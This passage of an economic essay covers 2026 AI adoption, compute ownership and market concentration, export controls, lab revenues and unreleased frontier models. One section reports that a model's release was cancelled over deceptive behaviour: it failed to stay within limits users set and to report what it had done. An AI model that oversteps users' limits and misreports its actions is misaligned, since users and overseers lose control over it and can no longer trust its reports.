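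McKinsey's yearly survey comes closer to measuring how much firms use AI. The 2026 round collected 1,719 responses online from 97 countries in May and June, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, according to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026). At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. An organisation that reports scaling agents may still be doing so in only one department. Across all respondents, 12 per cent were scaling agents in IT, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing.

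McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that only 37 per cent of respondents reported any positive effect from AI on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. The previous McKinsey report had found 39 per cent (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), a difference that chance could easily produce. Yet eight in ten respondents to the 2026 survey said AI had made them personally more productive. Either people overrate their own gains or those gains don't reach the organisation's profits. The share reporting a positive effect could also stay flat while the effect itself grew, because a firm whose gain from AI increased tenfold would still count once.

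### Where the gains get lost

Software offers the best evidence because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent. Releases of finished software rose by 30 per cent, with no matching increase in downloads.

A simple model shows how both of the first two figures could be right. Suppose coding is a fraction f of the work behind a release, AI makes that part a times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

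1 / (1 − f + f/a)

With a at 2.8 (an increase of 180 per cent) and output at 1.3, f comes to about 0.36, so coding would be about 36 per cent of the work. The rest would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval. Even if coding took no time at all, this team would release only 56 per cent more software. These figures are rough, because 180 per cent is the top of the reported range and activity can include code that nobody keeps. But the same arithmetic applies to any job in which AI speeds up one step, which is a reason to expect modest results in firms that have bought AI and changed nothing else.

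Token counts would measure how heavily firms use AI more directly than any survey, because they record how much work the models do. But there is little public data on how token use is divided among firms. Allen raises the possibility that a few uses, such as software engineering, alone account for enough tokens to justify the investment in AI, but says researchers haven't yet established this.

AI use is very likely spread unevenly among firms. An employee who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day, at 1,000 tokens each, uses 20,000 tokens. The British cyber tests described earlier allowed an agent up to 2.5 million tokens for one attempt at a task. Eight attempts at that limit use as many tokens as 1,000 such employees use in a day. A software company with a dozen programmers could therefore account for more AI work than a bank where everybody has a chatbot, but the Census Bureau would count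 each firm as one user.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the best-known explanation for this pattern in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adoption, when people and organisations change what they do. Models can improve in months, but adoption takes longer because organisations have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and work out who is liable for mistakes.

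They add that benchmarks exaggerate how ready a model is. A system can pass a law exam and still be unfit to handle a case, because the exam leaves out most of what a lawyer does. Where errors are dangerous, firms and regulators want evidence of reliability that comes only from slow, supervised use. The precedent they cite most is the electric motor. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and workflows around many small motors. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, however quickly the leading models improve.

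Goldschlag provides historical figures for comparing the speed of adoption. Electricity's share of power in American manufacturing rose from 9 to 53 per cent between 1909 and 1929, or 0.12 a year in log-odds. The share of employed adults using a computer at work rose from 24.6 per cent in 1984 to 49.8 per cent in 1997, or 0.09 a year. The Census Bureau's AI figure was also 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. At its recent pace, it would reach 49.8 per cent in a little over two years, compared with thirteen years for computers.

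So adoption in the narrow sense has been about four to six times faster than for those technologies, which counts against reading "normal" as "as slow as electricity". But Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that electricity's 53 per cent was its share of the power factories ran on, so it measured depth of use. The matching figure for AI would be its share of the work done in firms, which was still very small, judging by 1.5 hours a week.

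Spending provides better evidence against them. The number of American firms using AI grew about 1.4-fold between November 2025 and October 2026, while the leading AI companies' revenue has been growing several-fold a year. If business revenue tripled while the number of customers grew 1.4-fold, the average customer would be spending about twice as much. Firms don't usually double their spending on something stuck at the experimental stage. The rise from 27 to 40 per cent of large organisations scaling agents also suggests that firms are moving beyond experiments. So does another McKinsey result, reported by Fullstory, in which 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

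Agents may also weaken the electric-motor comparison. A motor couldn't redesign the factory, but an agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's other systems, which removes part of the delay. It still can't decide who is liable for its mistakes or persuade a manager to give up a department.

I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI's effects so far but too confident about the timescale. Firms' spending on AI reflects the benefits they hope for as well as those they already get, and some of it will turn out to be waste. People have also expected more change than has happened. The share of McKinsey's respondents who predicted AI-related job losses in 2025 was about double the share who reported any a year later.

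The flat 22 per cent at smaller organisations is harder to explain by spending. They can buy the same agents at the same prices as large organisations. If access or price were the obstacle, the fall in prices over that year should have helped them most. The lack of change suggests that they are short of people who can reorganise the work, a service no AI supplier yet sells.

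## Who owns the computers and collects the revenue

A few companies own most of the computers that run AI models. In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its computing hardware could draw about 946 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. By November a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses Amazon's chips, had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

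The order of the two sites is uncertain because they are only 10 per cent apart and about a fifth of Epoch's estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4. Epoch often has to infer a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite pictures.

As of their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined total of about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, by Tom's Hardware's count. They later raised the total. Some of that money pays for things other than AI data centres, such as Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so $725 billion would build about 19 of them if the companies bought nothing else.

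### Five owners

Epoch converts different kinds of chip into H100-equivalents so that it can add them up. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million of these, a quarter of the total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. The five American firms' combined share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

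Nvidia discloses that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre sales, but not how much each customer buys. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. The estimate of the combined share is therefore more reliable than the estimate for any single company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that rents them out, and notes that outside investors own part of some of the data centres.

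The figures also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025. Some of the new chips may not belong to Google, because Anthropic planned to buy TPUs outright in 2026.

Governments and universities used to own a much larger share of the largest computers. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found in *GPU Clusters* that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Their data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, but they think the overall distribution is about right.

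*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) describes the same shift and extends the trends to 2030, when the leading machine would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. The largest site on Epoch's current list, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 gigawatts in the spring of 2028. If the record for power capacity kept growing at the pace that implies, it would be near 7 gigawatts in mid-2030. That's a little short of the projection, but Epoch lists only projects already under construction, so a larger one could still appear.

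### Four answers from one index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, comes out very differently depending on who counts as holding a chip.

Counting owners, the five largest shares give

25² + 17² + 12.5² + 11² + 5² ≈ 1,220

The remaining chips have many owners. If none of them owns more than Oracle, they add at most 150 points, so the total lies between about 1,200 and 1,400. The U.S. Department of Justice would call that moderately concentrated.

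Listing companies by the chips they use, rather than the chips they own, adds OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of chip use for December 2025.

| Developer | Computing power used (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
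| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, allowing three months to install delivered chips. The five developers used 38 per cent of them, and their squared shares contribute only about 330 points to the HHI. Nobody has a full list of the other users, which include Meta's and Google's recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and hosts of open-weight models. If none of them used more than OpenAI, the HHI for all users was below about 1,000.

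A measure of frontier development alone could leave out the other users. The five developers' shares of their combined total are 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10 per cent, which gives an HHI of about 2,220. Five equal developers would give 2,000, so most of that figure comes from counting only five.

The count by country gives the highest number of the four. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, based on customs records and domestic production figures, that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The squares of those two shares alone add up to about 5,280 (72² + 10²).

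| What the shares measure | HHI |
|---|---|
| Tenants, all users in the world | 330 to 1,000 |
| Owners of chips | 1,200 to 1,400 |
| Tenants, five frontier developers only | 2,220 |
| Countries where the chips are | 5,300 to 5,600 |

Concentration is high further up the supply chain too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's chips, which puts the HHI for chip designers above 3,600. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so the HHI for manufacturers is close to the maximum of 10,000.

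Which figure matters depends on the risk. A start-up that wants to rent chips needs them to have many owners. The country figure is the relevant one for a government that fears another government's restrictions. Everyone is exposed to an accident or a war in Taiwan.

A data centre's user can change faster than its owner. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centres now names SpaceXAI as Colossus 1's owner and Anthropic as its user. The deal did not change the HHI for owners, but moving 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December table raises the index for the five developers from 2,220 to about 2,360.

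Anthropic now rents computers from SpaceX, Google and Amazon, and at least the first two sell models that compete with its own. OpenAI depends on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Having several suppliers gives each developer some protection against losing one, but the index doesn't measure that protection.

### Room to grow

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and they have been adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. If two companies with a 20 per cent share kept up those rates, their share after t years would be

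share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It would double in about two and a half years and reach 80 per cent in just under five. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration, since nobody expects both rates to hold that long.

The two companies would then have little computing power left to take from other users, and their own could grow only as fast as the world produced chips. To sustain fourfold growth, capital spending would have to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. Total spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 1 per cent of world output. Epoch concludes that frontier developers will slow down, dominate the industry, or both.

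The low HHI for tenants could be temporary. It was low at the end of 2025 because recommendation systems, smaller developers and other users still had most of the chips.

### The chips China can't buy

The United States requires licences to export advanced AI chips to China, so Nvidia designed weaker chips, such as the H800 and the H20, for Chinese customers. The US government then tightened controls on the H20 too, and Nvidia's official exports to China paused. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20.

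Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power run from 5 to 15 per cent, mostly because they count different things. The 5 per cent figure counts what Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to the roughly one million that Chinese companies officially own brings the share to about 8 per cent, near the 10 per cent Epoch gets from customs and production data. The 15 per cent figure comes from 2025 data on large clusters, which cover only a small part of the total.

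In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with chips being shipped legally to Malaysia and then smuggled into China, but it doesn't prove that this happened.

Huawei is unlikely to make up the shortfall soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of it as its domestic suppliers will make in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

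American policy can therefore change China's position more than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The article argues for keeping the export controls, but the scale of its example is easy to check. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would provide nearly three times the computing power that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

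Chinese companies have also been able to get around the limits by renting chips in data centres outside China to train their models. The tighter rental rules of late 2026 are aimed at this, but their effect won't appear in the ownership figures, which never included rented chips. Z.ai looks exposed to the new rules because its budget was small and computing already made up more than half of its costs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and its Chinese rival MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

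The rules limit what Chinese developers can train and how many customers they can serve. They don't stop an American company from hosting GLM-5.3 on American chips, because the weights are already public. Limits on Z.ai would therefore hurt users of open-weight models mainly through its next model, which might be weaker, released later or closed.

### $105 billion a year

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year in August 2026 and that Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are unaudited run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The companies' combined run rate was $30 billion at the start of the year.

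The two companies also count revenue differently. When customers buy a model through a cloud company, Anthropic counts everything they pay, while OpenAI counts only the part the cloud company passes on. If a customer paid $100 and the cloud company kept $40, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI would report $60 for the same sale. Anthropic's lead is therefore smaller than it looks, by an amount that depends on how much each company sells through cloud companies.

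You and Bye cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. By that estimate, Anthropic has about a third of the revenue and OpenAI a fifth. Their squared shares alone add roughly 1,450 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), and a third seller with another fifth would push the index past 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Companies that only develop models, such as Mistral and the specialised Chinese developers, each had revenue below $1 billion a year when last reported.

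Du finds that the market is becoming less concentrated. In his data, the HHI of model suppliers fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent. These can't be shares of revenue as You and Bye count it, because 13 per cent of even a $100 billion market would be $13 billion a year, far more than DeepSeek earns. Du also calls the 2026 figure moderately concentrated, which was right under the older limit of 2,500, but it is highly concentrated under the current limit of 1,800.

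The fall from 2023 is still believable, because OpenAI had almost no rivals then and Anthropic has since overtaken it in reported revenue. That change counts against the idea that the first company to get ahead stays ahead. But Anthropic is also an American developer of closed models with billions of dollars of rented chips.

### Most of the tokens, little of the money

Open-weight models look much stronger when measured by the volume of text they process. SemiAnalysis reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts them, was handling over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison slightly overstates Fireworks's relative size, because OpenAI's volume had five more months to grow and the figure excludes ChatGPT use.

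Chinese models' share of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, rose from about 20 per cent in June 2025 to 48 per cent a year later, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic?* (2026). *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing, puts DeepSeek alone at 17.6 per cent of tokens and Anthropic at 15.4 per cent. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

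Price explains most of the contrast. If supplier i sells qᵢ tokens at an average price of pᵢ, then

revenue share = qᵢpᵢ / (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ)

If open-weight models process 80 per cent of tokens at 50 cents per million, and closed models process the other 20 per cent at $10 per million, closed models account for 83 per cent of the revenue. If the price of open-weight models then halved and their share of tokens rose to 85 per cent, their share of revenue would still fall from 17 to 12 per cent.

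Fireworks shows how large the difference can be. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate of $65 billion is about $178 million a day. To earn that from 40 trillion tokens a day, Fireworks would have to charge an average of $4.45 per million. OpenAI's economy model, GPT-6 Luna, costs at most 50 cents per million, so few customers would pay Fireworks that much for an ordinary open-weight model.

The maker of an open-weight model also doesn't automatically receive what users pay to use it. When Fireworks serves someone else's model, it keeps the customer's payment unless the licence requires a fee. A company that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't pay anyone for tokens, and nobody outside the company counts the tokens it generates.

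OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, so they are more sensitive to price than a bank with a yearly contract. Wing points out that chatbots such as ChatGPT and China's Doubao carry far more traffic than OpenRouter. OpenRouter's figures are good evidence that open-weight models can do a lot of paid work, but they don't reliably represent the whole market.

### Why scale might leave only a few

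Moggi argues that the AI industry is concentrated because developers improve models mainly by using more computing power and data. This requires very large investments, which keep out newcomers. Each generation of models builds on the data, equipment and experience from the last, so companies that started early keep their advantage. The layers of the industry, from chips through cloud services to finished products, also fit together, and a company that controls several of them has an edge in each. Moggi therefore expects concentration to last as long as scaling remains the main way to improve models, even if regulators removed every unfair practice.

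The simplest part of the argument is about fixed costs. If a model costs F to develop and c per million tokens to run, and its maker sells q million tokens, the average cost is

average cost = F/q + c

A company that spends $10 billion developing a model and sells 10 quadrillion tokens has to recover $1 per million tokens on top of its running costs. A rival that spends the same amount but sells a tenth as many tokens has to recover $10 per million. The larger company can make a good profit charging $5, a price the smaller one can't match without losing money. As development costs rise with each generation of models, the market has room for fewer companies.

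Du's price data fit this loosely. Across 18 models, a 1 per cent higher training cost went with a 0.43 per cent higher price, so a model that cost ten times as much to train was about 2.7 times as expensive to use. Du suggests that sellers of costly models spread the expense over more customers. This is at most weak evidence, because the sample is small and the result loses statistical significance under a stricter test.

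The argument's weak point is that a follower's F can be much smaller than the leader's. Du puts the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million and DeepSeek-V3's at $5.4 million. This 63-fold difference came from using far fewer operations, not cheaper ones. These figures make following look cheaper than it is because they cover only the final training run, while most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments. Still, the follower does avoid many of the leader's failed experiments.

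### Why open models might undo it

When a company publishes a model's weights, F drops out of the calculation for everybody else, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards c. SemiAnalysis says this has made investors fear that open models will stay close enough to the best closed ones, at a fraction of the cost, to turn access to models into a commodity. That would be disastrous for the margins of OpenAI and Anthropic.

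A closed developer then has limited time to earn back its investment, F. If open-weight models match a new ability after L months, the developer needs a gross profit of about F/L a month during its lead. For the $10 billion model, that is $2.5 billion a month with a four-month lead and $1.25 billion with an eight-month lead. A shorter lead hurts the developer even if its model stays ahead throughout.

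SemiAnalysis is less worried about this than the investors are, and its staff's choice of model shows one reason. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the set of tests SemiAnalysis assembled, but the staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's products, such as Claude Code, and partly to developers tuning their models for public tests. Published weights don't include the finished tools that customers pay for along with the tokens.

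### What the margins show

If Moggi is right, a few companies should keep most of the revenue and charge well above their costs. If access to models is instead becoming a commodity, prices should fall close to the cost of computing and revenue should spread among many hosts. Revenue shares up to August 2026 supported Moggi, as two companies took more than half of the market while followers were only months behind them.

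Profits are harder to interpret. Epoch's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that expenses were two to three times revenue at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. This is some evidence against Anthropic having strong pricing power, which should have made its accounts look better than those of two much smaller Chinese companies. But a growing company pays today for the chips and research behind next year's sales, so it can make heavy losses while earning high margins on each token.

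Anthropic's finances had improved by the autumn. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 60 per cent of revenue at a run rate of $65 billion a year (about $16 billion a quarter). If computing was still only a little over half of its total costs, the company was close to breaking even or making a modest loss. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales inflates its revenue and the run rate may have risen during the quarter. Still, its costs had been two or three times its revenue, so the improvement is large, and commodity pricing would have had the opposite effect. OpenAI's president expected OpenAI to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than its annualised revenue in August.

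Moggi also warns against treating high revenue per employee as proof of efficiency. Anthropic brings in about $14 million per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. Epoch suggests that the companies' own use of AI might have made their staff more productive. Moggi reads the high figures as a sign of control over something scarce, since revenue measures what customers pay and not how much the staff produce. Given the size of the companies' computing bills, a more likely explanation is that they spend money on chips where others spend it on staff, so revenue per employee leaves out most of what they use to earn it.

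Most of the money therefore leaves the model companies. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and OpenAI spends $50 billion, which together equal about 85 per cent of their combined revenue run rate in August. Investors cover part of that bill, but the money goes largely to the same few firms at the top of the ownership list, which pass much of it on to Nvidia.

Free weights wouldn't change this, because companies that host open-weight models need chips from the same market. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which Epoch attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hosts of open-weight models can serve more customers with each chip, though. Epoch estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

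If models become a commodity, the owners of chips would be well placed to collect the profits, at least while chips stay scarce. In June 2026, however, capital spending by the chip owners Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. If AI revenue stops growing before the new data centres pay for themselves, their owners may have to rent out chips cheaply, and smaller developers would be among the first to benefit.

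## What unreleased models hide from public measures

Some of these chips run models that no customer can use. The measures discussed so far mostly miss them, which can make the open-weight lag look too short, as Epoch AI warns. The correction is simple for anyone who knows how long companies wait before they release:

lag behind the best private model = lag behind the public frontier + D

D is the time between a company first having an ability in-house and releasing a model that has it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. If Anthropic had been using a model of that level for two months before it released Fable 5.1, Moonshot was about four months behind. At the frontier's pace of 14 ECI points a year, public measures miss a little over one point for each month of delay.

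Companies rarely publish D, but OpenAI gave some clues about it in 2026, when it published the work of one unreleased model and announced that it was holding back another.

### Mathematics from a model without a name

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model that it had neither released nor named. *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid OpenAI service.

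If each family counts as one solved problem, the model solved about 9 per cent of them. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each solved problem required about 32 hours of such computing. A university mathematics department could probably afford that, so the obstacle for outsiders was access to the model.

Customers of other companies could still do some work of this kind. Days earlier, Meta said that mathematicians had used its Muse Spark model, through an ordinary chat window, to help write six papers that solved five open problems. We can't infer from this how far ahead OpenAI's model was, because the mathematicians contributed to the solutions and the two models worked on different problems.

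OpenAI announced three more results from internal models later in October. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves concentrate. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи* dates the proof to 18 October and the disproof to 16 October. OpenAI had a version of each in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, by the next day. The third result concerns quantum field theory. KultureGeek's *OpenAI annionce trois nouvelles percées scientifiques et change sa méthode de publication* reports that OpenAI withheld its papers on the third result at the request of the physicists reviewing them.

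Mathematicians had not confirmed the most famous claims by December. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* describes AI-assisted proofs about fluid motion (the Navier-Stokes equations) and prime numbers (the Riemann hypothesis) as unverified. A proof can pass Lean and still need human review, because Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. If many of the results fail that review, the unreleased model was not as far ahead as it seemed.

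OpenAI never named the mathematics model, so outsiders can't tell whether its customers now have it. OpenAI had already described that model as an "internal frontier model" when it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra as its "new frontier model" in November.

In a similar case in 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* notes that prediction markets, using slightly stricter rules, had put the chance of an AI gold by the end of the year below 20 per cent. Some of the benefit had already reached customers, because OpenAI had used the same reinforcement learning system to train ChatGPT Agent. The model itself took longer to reach them, and The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reports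 that an OpenAI researcher was still promising a release "in the coming months".

### The Astra that OpenAI held back

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because it fell short of the company's safety standards, according to a New York Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within the limits users had set or at telling them what it had done. The company reportedly kept the model as a base for further training.

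GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra grew out of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Even if GPT-6.1 Astra was already as capable in September, that level of ability appeared in public indices only about seven weeks late. The delay amounts to roughly 2 ECI points, which would barely change an estimate of how concentrated the frontier is.

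Meanwhile, smaller models of the same generation reached customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October at a tenth of the per-token price of GPT-6 Astra, the older flagship, and claimed that it matched Astra on a test of professional work. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra also reached the higher of OpenAI's two danger levels for cyber ability.

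### Weaknesses in encryption

The clearest example of a hidden ability came from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet traffic secret. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* reports that Anthropic found the results with unreleased Claude models. The main result was a quantum algorithm that, in theory, solves some of the mathematical problems behind these methods faster than before, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

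In a more serious case two days later, three American security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography already in use, though the threat was neither immediate nor widespread (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). By 3 December OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and others were backing a faster move to post-quantum methods. The government hadn't said what the discoveries were, or whether they went beyond Anthropic's published papers, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

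In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned. This costly change is better evidence that the weaknesses matter than the statement alone.

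Two companies made such discoveries independently, so neither had a monopoly on the ability. But both are closed-model developers that already lead the public indices. Both are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping with new attacks, so customers may not get this ability even when the models go on sale.

### How internal use could widen the gap

A company can also use an unreleased model to develop the next one. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues examined this feedback loop, in which better models speed up the research that produces still better models. If rivals get each model only when it goes on sale, the leader's research speeds up before theirs does.

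Suppose laboratories A and B both start at 170 on the ECI and each would normally gain 14 points a year. For one year, a private model makes A's progress 10 per cent faster. A finishes at 185.4 and B at 184. The gap of 1.4 points equals about five weeks of progress at B's normal speed. If A then sells the model and B gets the same speed-up, the gap stops growing but doesn't close.

| A's advantage in speed for one year | Gap in ECI points | The same gap in months of B's normal progress |
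|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 30 per cent | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 57 per cent | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| 100 per cent | 14.0 | 12.0 |

The third row matches the average gap between closed and open-weight models in early 2026. A would need to be more than 50% faster for a year to build a lead that large over a rival that started level.

A small advantage can last, though, if A always has a newer research assistant than B. If the speed-up from the newest model rises by *a* percentage points each year, and B gets each model *D* years after A, then A's speed advantage is always *a* × *D* percentage points. If *a* is 20 and *D* is a quarter of a year, A is always 5 percentage points faster and gains another 0.7 ECI points on B every year, even though it eventually sells every model it builds. A delay of half a year would double that yearly gain.

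The feedback loop could make progress speed up for both laboratories. Suppose every ECI point gained adds a fraction k to the original pace:

pace = 14 × (1 + k × points gained)

The pace then doubles every ln(2) / (14k) years. That is about five years if k is 0.01 and one year if k is 0.05. The model leaves out the possibility that discoveries get harder to make, which would slow or stop the loop.

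If A and B follow the same curve, B stays the same number of months behind A while the gap in points grows. The lag in months would grow only if A had something B couldn't get, such as a model A refused to sell or more chips for experiments.

### Whether research is already speeding up

Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development reports that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figures may not be exact. Despite this increase, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

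Those two findings are compatible. The earlier formula for software releases also applies here, with AI speeding up only a fraction f of the work. If f is 0.26, output would rise by at most 35 per cent even if Claude did its part instantly, because people would still do the other 74 per cent. To double output, Claude would have to take over at least half the work. This is a rough limit, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead and a task's share of the work may differ from its share of the time. Experiments also need time to run on the chips.

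OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement is further evidence that its models help with research. In its rules, OpenAI compares that level to giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The rating is based partly on tests that include diagnosing failed OpenAI experiments, writing faster code for OpenAI's chips and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi calls the improvement on the training test a huge jump but doubts that the tests alone give a good picture.

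OpenAI calls Astra the first model at this level that it has deployed externally, so an internal model may have reached it earlier. Rivals can also use Astra now that it is for sale, which limits any lead OpenAI gets from it.

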